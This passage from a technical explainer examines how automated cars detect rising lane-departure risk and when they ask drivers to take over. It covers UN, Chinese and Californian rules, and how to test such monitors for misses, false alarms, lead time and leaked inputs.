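The ten-second wait is even harder to reconcile with a monitor that predicts a lane departure only three seconds ahead. The car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, which the regulation defines as a very unlikely fault in the system, such as the loss of an essential control unit, or a vehicle fault such as brake failure. If no part is faulty, uncertainty about a worn lane line does not clearly qualify. Emergency manoeuvres are for imminent collisions with a road user or an obstacle. The clearest remaining option is to slow down, although a manufacturer could argue that the car must stop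 if it cannot locate the lane.

### Recognising limits without estimating uncertainty

The regulation's main provisions require the system to recognise every situation in which it must return control to the driver. They do not require it to estimate its uncertainty or the probability of leaving the lane. The manufacturer declares the types of situation in which the system must return control, and a technical service, the body that carries out the approval tests, assesses the system.

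Some provisions come close to requiring an uncertainty estimate. The system must check itself continuously for failures and limit its speed according to what its sensors can detect in the current conditions. It also needs a strategy, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver, for conditions that shorten its detection range.

The United Nations text also states that a single perception malfunction without a failure should not cause a hazardous event. This could apply when the camera works properly but the software follows the wrong line. The manufacturer must describe how the design handles such malfunctions and demonstrate that it is safe. The design could include an uncertainty monitor or an independent source of path information.

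The manufacturer still has to decide how faint a line can become before it counts as missing, how long the car can rely on a substitute, and what risk justifies a request. One approved car might make a request at a 0.1% risk of leaving the lane and another at 1%. The main provisions do not limit false alarms either, so the manufacturer also decides how often the car can interrupt the driver needlessly. As written, the duty to recognise every such situation allows no misses, but every monitor tested so far on a reasonably varied set of failures has missed some. In practice, the requirement therefore depends on what evidence the technical service accepts.

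The car's mandatory data recorder would hold little information about these decisions. It stores the reason for each request, but a request caused by a doubtful path would probably be recorded as an "unplanned event", the same category as roadworks or snow. The recorder does not have to store a risk score. Its list of events includes deliberate lane crossings to pass an obstacle but not unintentional crossings, so a car could drift out of its lane and back without creating an entry.

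### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, classifies as Level 2. The driver supervises throughout, so the system never drives alone while waiting for an answer. According to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*, the original rules required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The system also had to monitor whether they were looking at the road, with alarms after they had looked away for five seconds.

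A drifting car can leave its lane in less than five seconds. In the track tests described earlier, one Level 2 car drifted fast enough to reach the line from the lane centre in about 2.2 seconds. If the driver looked away, the car could therefore leave its lane before the first alarm.

The rules are also becoming less restrictive. ETSC, a European road safety organisation, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a UN working party endorsed changes in January 2026 that let the car overtake without the driver's confirmation. The driver may have both hands off the wheel on motorways but must hold it on other roads. ETSC calls the resulting technology risky. A draft from March 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would add a definition of "target lane" and change what a car must do at the limits of its system. The definition matters more once the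 car can start a lane change by itself, because the driver may not know which lane it is aiming for.

### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) notes that it does not cover automated parking. TechNode reports that it replaces a recommended standard from 2024. The official Chinese text is in the national standards database.

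蔺 reports that a Level 3 system must monitor the driver's ability to take over and be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Inspectors will examine the manufacturer's safety processes and its safety file for the product, and an independent laboratory will run confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track and on the road.

The GlobalAutoRegs summary suggests that China's rules for an unanswered request are stricter than the UN's. In China, every Level 3 system must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes a roadside stop unsafe. UN Regulation 157 does not require a system limited to 60 km/h to be able to change lanes.

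### The new UN rules and the US position

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems in general, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they should be in force in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is plausible for Regulation 185, since Regulation 157 also took about seven months to enter into force, from June 2020 to January 2021.

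The new rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. They rely on a safety case rather than a single performance figure. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A manufacturer could include a calibrated estimate of lane-departure risk in that evidence, but does not have to.

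The new rules may also overlap with Regulation 157. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt a lane-keeping system from that regulation if it already has approval under the new one. Guidance on the new rules is still in draft. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a November 2026 version clarifies that a system may combine sensor data with a map while driving. The guidance is not binding, but it supports using a map to check doubtful lane lines.

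The United States took part in this work, and UN News lists it among the supporters, but that does not make the rules US law. In January 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requested public comments on the draft, including on possible conflicts with US standards. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of a global regulation, or to explain in writing why it cannot. In November, the United States, China, the European Union and four other countries proposed a second phase of work, with draft amendments due by January 2029.

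BMW is retreating from Level 3 and Mercedes-Benz is expected to follow, so these rules apply to few private cars for now. That may change in China, where the industry researcher Ji Xuehong (纪雪洪), quoted by 蔺, expects Level 3 cars to be in large-scale use by 2027.

### What the car can do as uncertainty rises

A request is only one possible response to uncertainty. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that an uncertainty score has meaning only in relation to how the rest of the system uses it. They begin with a requirement for the whole system:

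$$P(C(u)>c)<\alpha$$

Here *u* is the driving command, *C(u)* is its cost, and the designer chooses the limits *c* and *α*. The researchers then derive requirements for the uncertainty score from how the planner and controller respond to it. For lane keeping, the cost could be how far the car crosses the line, with *c* set to zero and *α* to 0.1%. A cautious planner might stay within these limits using only a rough score, but even a perfect score doesn't help if the planner ignores it.

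The researchers' driving example uses one score for the spread around another road user's most likely movement and another for uncertainty about which of several movements will happen. Similarly, a car may be unsure of its exact position in a lane it has correctly identified, or unsure which lane it should be in. The best response depends on the kind of uncertainty.

| Response | Works best when | Main weakness |
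|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | The problem is brief, such as glare | Traffic behind may be much faster |
| **Hold the lane centre more strictly** | The car has identified the right lane | Follows a wrong lane just as strictly |
| **Share the steering** | The driver is already watching | The system may steer against a correct driver |
| **Stop in lane** | The car cannot safely go further | Other vehicles may hit it from behind |
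| **Reach the shoulder** | The car knows which lane it is in | Requires one or more lane changes |

Slowing down helps because it gives the car more time to examine each stretch of road, and the system or the driver more time to make a correction. With the one-degree steering error from the earlier example, halving the speed from 108 to 54 km/h cuts the sideways error after three seconds from 1.7 m to 0.42 m. Over the same distance, however, the sideways error is the same at either speed if nothing corrects it.

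Early braking also shortens the distance the car travels if nobody responds. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² from the start of the request, it slows to 58 km/h after ten seconds and stops after a total of 294 m instead of 524 m. But a car travelling at 58 km/h on a fast motorway is a hazard, so a high rate of false alarms would make this response dangerous.

Holding the lane centre more strictly reduces errors in planning and steering. Halving both errors in the earlier table lowers the total standard deviation from 0.35 m to 0.29 m, and the chance of being outside the lane at that instant from 2.2% to 0.6%. Stricter centring does not help if the car has identified the wrong centre line, as the Tesla at Mountain View appears to have done.

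Sharing the steering lets the driver correct the path while the system still provides some support. It helps little if the driver is reading, and a system that assigns high confidence to the wrong line will resist the driver's correction. Regulation 157 also limits how long sharing can last. When the driver takes over, the car may gradually reduce its steering support, but it may not automatically switch to another continuous steering function, such as Level 2 lane centring.

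Deglurkar and colleagues offer a way to compare such designs. They find the range of input errors for which a design's average cost stays below a limit, and count a design with a wider range as more robust. Suppose one planner tolerates lane-line errors of up to 0.3 m in either direction, and a version that slows down when unsure tolerates 0.5 m. The range grows from 0.6 m to 1.0 m, which the designer can weigh against slower journeys. The average can stay low despite rare but serious lane departures, so the probability requirement suits lane keeping better. The analysis also treats each planning decision separately, so it does not directly show how well a car would correct its path over several seconds.

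### Stopping in lane or reaching the shoulder

Stopping in lane avoids a lane change but leaves a stationary car in moving traffic. A driver approaching from behind at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 163 m to stop. If a bend, a hill or a lorry hides the stationary car until it is closer than that, the driver will have to swerve or will hit it.

To stop in its lane, the car must also be able to detect where the lane is. If the markings are not visible, the United Nations text requires the car to follow an appropriate path based on the surrounding traffic and the road. But the car may have made the request because it could not find such a path. Braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h takes another 163 m, which is far enough for a car on a poor path to enter the next lane.

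The shoulder is usually a better place to stop, but reaching it is harder. The car needs to locate the line it will cross, the far edge of the lane or shoulder it is entering, and any traffic approaching from behind. Regulation 157 requires it to assess that traffic and aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². From the fastest lane of a three-lane motorway, the car may have to move over three times to reach the shoulder.

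A car that is unsure which lane it is in could end up somewhere worse if it tries to pull over. Where traffic drives on the right, a car that wrongly believes it is in the rightmost lane could move right to reach the shoulder and stop in a live lane instead. It could also mistake a paved gore for a safe place to stop. Regulation 157 allows a lane change during the manoeuvre only if it can be considered to minimise risk, so such a car may have to stop where it is. As summarised, China's standard permits that only after a severe failure, so it is unclear what a car with no failed parts should do when it cannot identify its lane.

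A better approach is to act while the lines are still clear. When the risk begins to rise, the car could move to the slowest lane before it needs to make a request, so that reaching the shoulder later takes one lane change instead of three. Regulation 157 permits ordinary lane changes when there is a reason for them, but the system should aim not to start one if it has determined that a request will fall during the manoeuvre. As with the staged responses described earlier, this move needs a lower threshold than the request, but not so low that the extra lane changes cause more danger than they prevent.

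## Testing whether the requests work

A car that slows down, changes lanes or asks the driver to intervene because it is uncertain is safer only if it does so before real departures and seldom at other times. To test this, an engineer first defines a departure, counts events instead of frames, and sets the threshold on separate data. The engineer then reports misses, false alarms and lead time together, splits the results by road type, and tests the monitor in a closed loop, where the car's decisions affect what happens next. The order matters because changing the definition of a departure, for example, means recalculating every later number.

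### Defining a departure and counting it once

The test needs to measure lane departures against a surveyed map or lane lines that people have drawn on the video, because the car's own lane detection is unreliable, as the Mountain View crash showed.

The number of lane deviations found in Wang and Zhou's collection of takeovers from Level 2 systems depends heavily on the measure used. In 253 of 4,014 takeovers, the car strayed more than 0.85 m from the lane centre within three seconds before or after the system disengaged. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane starts to cross the line at about that distance. However, the measure required lane-line confidence above 0.5, and almost a third of the 5,781 takeovers screened had no valid value. The missing cases may include many with faint lines, which matter most here. The driver was also in control for the three seconds after the system disengaged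 and may have caused some of the deviations.

Their formula for the time until a drifting car crosses the line is

$$\mathrm{TLC}=\frac{w/2-|d|}{|\dot d|}$$

where *w* is the lane width, *d* the car's distance from the lane centre and *ḋ* its sideways speed. This gives the time until the centre of the car reaches the line. For a car that is 0.5 m off centre in a 3.5 m lane and drifting at 0.4 m/s, it gives 3.1 seconds. The side of the car reaches the line after only 0.75 seconds. A monitor that warned two seconds before the centre crossed would seem to be early, but the car would already be partly in the next lane.

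Each departure should count once, however many frames lead up to it. Suppose a test contains ten departures, with 30 frames before each. One monitor flags all 30 frames before five of the departures, and another flags 15 frames before each of the ten. Both flag half of the frames, but the first misses five departures and the second misses none. A run of false alarms should also count once.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

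The engineer chooses the threshold on one set of drives and records it before running the monitor on another set. Advani and colleagues did this strictly, using only training data to set their thresholds and scale the monitors' inputs, and keeping all frames from the same scene together. Grewal and colleagues fitted their thresholds to normal driving, but reported each monitor's results at the confidence level that worked best on the test failures, so their figures are probably a little optimistic.

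The test drives should also come from different drivers and roads than those used to develop the monitor. Otherwise, the monitor can score well by recognising a particular car or fork.

### Misses, false alarms and lead time

A monitor can do well on false alarms, departures detected or warning time by doing badly on another of the three, so a useful result reports them together. An example is "the monitor warned of 70% of lane departures at least five seconds ahead, with one false alarm per 20 hours".

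The false-alarm rate has to be extremely low because departures are rare. If departures would occur *λ* times an hour, the monitor catches a share *R* of them, and it raises *f* false alarms an hour, the share of requests that are justified is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{R\lambda}{R\lambda+f}$$

The table applies this to a car that would leave its lane once in 100 hours. The first monitor has the false-alarm rate found earlier for the 0.999 quantile, and the second monitor's rate is a hundred times lower.

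| Recall | False alarms per hour | Hits in 100 hours | False alarms in 100 hours | Justified requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 3.6 | 0.95 | 360 | 0.3% |
| **80%** | 0.036 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 18% |

The second monitor misses four times as many departures, but its requests are about 70 times as likely to be justified. Even so, more than four in five are unnecessary. Half of its requests would be justified if it raised only one false alarm every 125 hours.

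Better driving software makes this harder. If an update made departures ten times rarer and left the second monitor unchanged, the car would be safer, but only about 2% of the monitor's requests to drivers would be justified.

### How many departures a test needs

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of departures. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of catching *n* independent departures in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at

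$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 299$$

The carmaker therefore needs about 300 departures without a miss to support the claim with 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, the number rises to 473.

If a car leaves its lane once every 100 hours, recording 299 departures would take about 30,000 hours of driving, or more than three years without a break. A carmaker also cannot let cars leave their lanes on public roads to collect data, so most departures have to come from simulators and test tracks. The false alarm rate is much quicker to test. About 83 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm is enough to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.036 an hour.

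The 299 departures must be independent, and recorded ones often are not. If *k* departures come from each place and their outcomes have a correlation *ρ*, the effective number is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If 300 simulated departures are split evenly among 30 forks, and results at the same fork have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 55 independent departures. Catching all 300 would show that the miss rate is below about 5%, not below 1% as it would if the departures were independent.

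### Splitting the results by road type

A monitor's overall score depends on the mix of roads in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of departures on straight roads and 50% on bends. In a test with 90 departures on straights and 10 on bends, its recall is about 91%. If half of the departures in real use happen on bends, its recall drops to about 73%. The difference between road types can be large. In the audit by Advani and colleagues, the best monitor's AUROC fell to about 0.70 on strongly curved paths.

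Wang and Zhou's data suggest some categories to start with. Among 749 safety-critical takeovers, reviewers labelled 122 as involving a sharp curve, 69 a change in the road's layout (such as a merge), and 58 poorly visible lane lines. Testing the full 299 departures in each of five categories would require about 1,500 departures. A more realistic aim might be 59 departures per category without a miss, which would show that the miss rate in each is below 5%.

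### BATON and the driver's own inputs

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these steps to recordings of everyday driving with Level 2 systems. Volunteers recorded the road, the cabin and the car's signals with a device on the windscreen. The collection is still growing, so the researchers froze part of it as a benchmark, which contains 162.1 hours of driving by 150 drivers and 1,793 takeovers. In 96% of the recorded switches to or from automation, openpilot was available for steering and the car's own adaptive cruise control for speed.

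A model receives a five-second window of data and predicts whether the driver will take over in the next three seconds. The researchers trained their models on 104 drivers, tuned them on 26 others and tested them on the remaining 20. They also scored each takeover as a single event, using the highest score the model gave to any window before it. They divided the rest of the driving into three-second pieces and used the model's highest score in each.

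The benchmark has two versions because a driver usually presses a pedal or turns the wheel before the automation switches off. A model that receives these signals can get a good score by recognising a takeover that has already begun. The stricter version removes the driver's braking, accelerator and steering inputs. It also requires every window before a takeover to end at least one second before the driver acts.

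The table shows how removing information affected one model, a set of decision trees that used summary statistics of the car's signals.

| Information available to the model | Average precision | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| **All signals, including whether the automation is on** | 0.520 | 0.120 |
| **Without the automation's status and internal commands** | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| **Also without the driver's inputs, and ending a second before the driver acts** | 0.056 | 0.035 |

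The model performed only slightly worse without the automation's status, but barely better than guessing without the driver's inputs. Longer windows of 30 or 60 seconds, video from both cameras and more complex networks did not help much, and the best average precision was 0.070.

When given the driver's inputs, the best model caught 28% of takeovers (61 of 217) at one false alarm an hour. It caught 24% at least two seconds ahead and 12% three seconds ahead. At two false alarms an hour, the best model caught 32%. Without the driver's inputs, the best model caught at most 2% (two of 92).

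Even these figures may slightly overstate how well the requests work, because the researchers used the test drives themselves to find the threshold that gave one false alarm an hour. The same threshold could give a different rate on new drives. Counting in three-second pieces, however, makes the requests look worse, because a ten-second false alarm counts three or four times.

Takeovers are also far more common than lane departures. The test drives contained 217 takeovers in about 16 hours. The model's warnings included 61 hits and 16 false alarms, so 79% were correct. If lane departures occurred once per 100 hours and the recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 0.3% of warnings would be correct.

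### Why a takeover is only a proxy for a departure

Drivers began 92.5% of the takeovers in the BATON benchmark themselves, so it mainly measures whether a model can predict what a driver will do. That is only loosely related to whether the car will leave its lane, because drivers take over to turn at a junction and may fail to take over when the car is drifting.

Routine takeovers were common in Wang and Zhou's separate dataset, where 9,863 of 16,446 takeovers (60%) involved a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light or similar control. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes earlier work that sorted 739 takeovers by Tesla and Cadillac drivers into four groups. Only one group consisted of evasive manoeuvres. The others were normal, braking and accelerating takeovers.

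A monitor that predicted lane departures perfectly could therefore do badly on BATON. It would give no warning before a driver turned off the main road, which would count as a miss. If it warned of a real drift and the driver ignored it, that would count as a false alarm. The near-chance result shows that these signals reveal little about a driver's intentions, but not that lane departures are equally hard to predict.

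The pooled score also combines kinds of takeover with very different results. The event-level average precision was 0.72 when only the steering assistance switched off, but 0.05 when steering and speed control switched off together.

### openpilot's own prediction

openpilot's driving network already estimates the probability that the system will disengage, at five points in the near future. The BATON researchers recovered these estimates for 26 drives, only five of which were in the test set. On those five, openpilot's estimates had an average precision of 0.293, against a base rate of 0.122. The decision trees reached 0.771 on the same data.

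The comparison favours the trees because they had the driver's pedal and steering signals. The researchers also used openpilot's estimate for a four-second period, although the task was to predict takeovers within three seconds. The sample was very small, with 30 takeovers in five drives. It was also unusual, since the trees' average precision was 0.771 on these drives but 0.479 on the full test set.

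The result shows that a working driving system can produce a score with some information about upcoming takeovers. It leaves open whether a carmaker could use that score to decide when to issue requests. Only three takeovers remained when the driver's inputs were withheld, too few to measure anything.

### How leaked inputs improve a score

An input leaks the answer if it contains information the monitor would not have when it had to decide. The driver's steering is a leak in a test of early warning, because by then the driver has already noticed the problem, but it is a legitimate input in a test of how smoothly the car gives up control. The engineer therefore has to check that the information in each input would be available by the time the request had to be made.

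Timing can leak the driver's response into a test's inputs even when every input looks harmless. Wang and Zhou found that, across takeovers with braking or steering, the driver's first action came a median of 0.08 seconds before the system disengaged. If a test counts back from the disengagement, some of its final frames will therefore include the start of the driver's response. Counting back from the driver's first action avoids this, and leaving a gap of about a second before that action allows for movements too small for the sensors to register.

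Testing a model on the same drivers it was trained on can also inflate its score. When Wang and colleagues tested their decision trees on later drives by the same people, average precision rose from 0.479 to 0.532 for predicting takeovers and from 0.236 to 0.454 for predicting when drivers would switch the automation on. A carmaker may want a monitor that learns its owner's habits, but a score from familiar drivers is a poor guide to how well the monitor will work for a new one.

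A simple check is to remove suspicious inputs one group at a time and see how far the score falls. A sharp fall does not prove a leak, since the inputs may be useful for good reasons, but it shows the engineer where to look.

### Testing in a closed loop

Open-loop tests, in which the car never drives its own planned path, can hide slow departures. Suppose a planner has a bias that moves the car 5 cm to the right every second. A car that followed the planner would use up a 0.8 m margin in 16 seconds. In an open-loop test, however, each three-second path ends only 15 cm off, and the next frame starts from the human driver's position again. The departure never occurs, so the test cannot show whether the monitor would catch it.

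An open-loop test also leaves out the effects of the monitor's decisions. If the car slows down when its risk score rises, the camera images change, the score may fall, and the car may speed up again. A recording cannot show this cycle or whether a request would have prevented the lane departure.

A closed-loop test runs the same situations with and without the monitor. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, did this for faulty route commands, such as an instruction to skip a required checkpoint. They simulated 108 runs for each method. The car completed its mission in 44% of runs without a monitor and 73% with theirs, which intervened about five times per run. Another method, which checked only for collision risk, intervened about 50 times per run, but the car completed 40% of its missions, no better than without a monitor. An open-loop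 count of warnings could have made this method seem better at catching problems than theirs.

For requests to intervene, the simulation also needs a driver. The engineer can draw a response time at random from measured takeovers, keep the car on its planned path until that time has passed, and then let a model of a human driver steer. Including the driver can change the result a great deal. Based on the earlier takeover times, about 22% of drivers who had been watching a film would have taken over within five seconds. If a monitor warned of 95% of lane departures exactly five seconds ahead, drivers who had been watching a film would be in control in time for only about 21% of all departures.

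### Testing whether an alarm is usable

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, August 2026) shows how to test whether an alarm comes in time to help. The researchers studied a small simulated car that plans by minimising an objective function while keeping clear of other vehicles. Its planner also calculates how much the objective would improve if the car could pass each vehicle a little more closely. The sum of these values, called dual stress, is high when the car has few ways to escape. They compared dual stress with 15 detectors based on distance, speed and time to collision.

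The researchers set every threshold on 500 scenarios of crossing traffic, allowing each detector to raise false alarms in at most 10% of the harmless ones. They opened the test set of 2,000 new scenarios only after fixing these thresholds. For each collision, they calculated the last moment when braking could still prevent it. An alarm counted only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before that moment.

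Of 316 collisions, 309 had a usable deadline. Dual stress gave a timely alarm in 213 of these, and the 15 distance-based detectors together did so in 146. At least one of the two methods was in time in 75% of the 309. The other 78 collisions all produced an alarm, but it came too late, typically by about 0.05 seconds. Counting any alarm before impact as a success would have made the combined rate appear to be 100%.

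The researchers then tested whether the alarms could prevent crashes. In 85 collisions, only dual stress had given a timely alarm. They reran these scenarios unchanged except that the car braked fully from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of the 85 collisions. Because the simulator gives exactly the same result each time it runs the same scenario, the braking must have prevented those collisions.

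But the study lacks a control arm in which the car brakes just as hard when there is no alarm. In crossing traffic, braking at almost any moment changes when the car reaches the danger point, so it might prevent many collisions by luck. If, for example, braking at random times would have avoided 60 of the 85 collisions, the timing of the alarm would account for only 22 of the 82 successes. Chahine and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison still needs to be done.

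Another reason for the high success rate is that the 85 cases included only alarms that came while, by calculation, braking could still prevent the collision. The new runs therefore mainly confirm that the calculated deadline for braking was accurate. They do not show what would happen if the car braked fully on each false alarm. In a separate test of merging traffic, giving way at the alarm was safe but did not increase the gap between the vehicles, and accelerating instead took the car off the road.

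The results themselves do not apply to lane departures. The car was a simulated one-tenth-scale model, the other vehicles moved at constant speed, and the dual stress score deliberately excluded the road boundaries. The method would transfer well, though. A lane-keeping version could use four sets of runs:

| Situation | Response | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Car would leave its lane** | None | How many departures occur |
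| **Car would leave its lane** | Driver takes over after the request | How many the request prevents |
| **Car would leave its lane** | Driver takes over at an unrelated time | How many any takeover would prevent |
| **Car would stay in its lane** | Driver takes over after a false alarm | How much harm false alarms cause |

The deadline would be the last moment at which the driver could still keep the car in its lane, allowing for the time the driver needs to respond. The engineer could also use the final row to estimate the burden of a request, which is an input to the threshold calculation.

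### Why disengagement counts are not enough

Companies that test automated cars have often reported how many times the automation switched off, because these events are easy to count. But this count is a poor measure of whether the requests to intervene are well judged. Suppose two cars each face 100 situations in which they would leave their lane, and their drivers take over only when asked.

| | Car A | Car B |
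|---|---|---|
| **Timely requests** | 95 | 30 |
| **Misses** | 5 | 70 |
| **False alarms** | 105 | 10 |
| **Recorded disengagements** | 200 | 40 |

Car B has a fifth as many disengagements but leaves its lane 14 times as often. The disengagement count includes unnecessary takeovers and leaves out lane departures that nobody noticed. Cautious test drivers would distort it further by adding takeovers that neither car had requested.

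California dropped this measure when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and did not give meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled among the data the DMV collects.

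The new reports should contain fewer routine takeovers, but someone still has to decide which takeovers qualify. It is unclear whether a takeover would count if every part was working but the software chose the wrong path. People can also disagree about why a driver took over. When members of Wang and Zhou's team labelled 325 clips a second time without seeing the first labels, the two sets agreed in 79.4% of cases. Takeover reports also cannot include lane departures in which nobody took over.

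An engineer can check whether a takeover was needed by recreating the scene in a simulator and letting the automation continue from the moment the driver took over. This works only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that caused the problem, such as faded paint or low sun.

Wang and Zhou's dataset consists of 20-second clips around takeovers, so it cannot provide a false-alarm rate. That requires continuous recordings, which are also the only way to find cases where the car failed to request intervention in time and nobody noticed. The engineer can pick hours of driving at random, including uneventful ones, and compare the car's position with a surveyed map. If a check of 500 hours out of 10,000 finds two lane departures without a timely request, the best estimate for all 10,000 hours is 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 144, because the check found only two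 cases.
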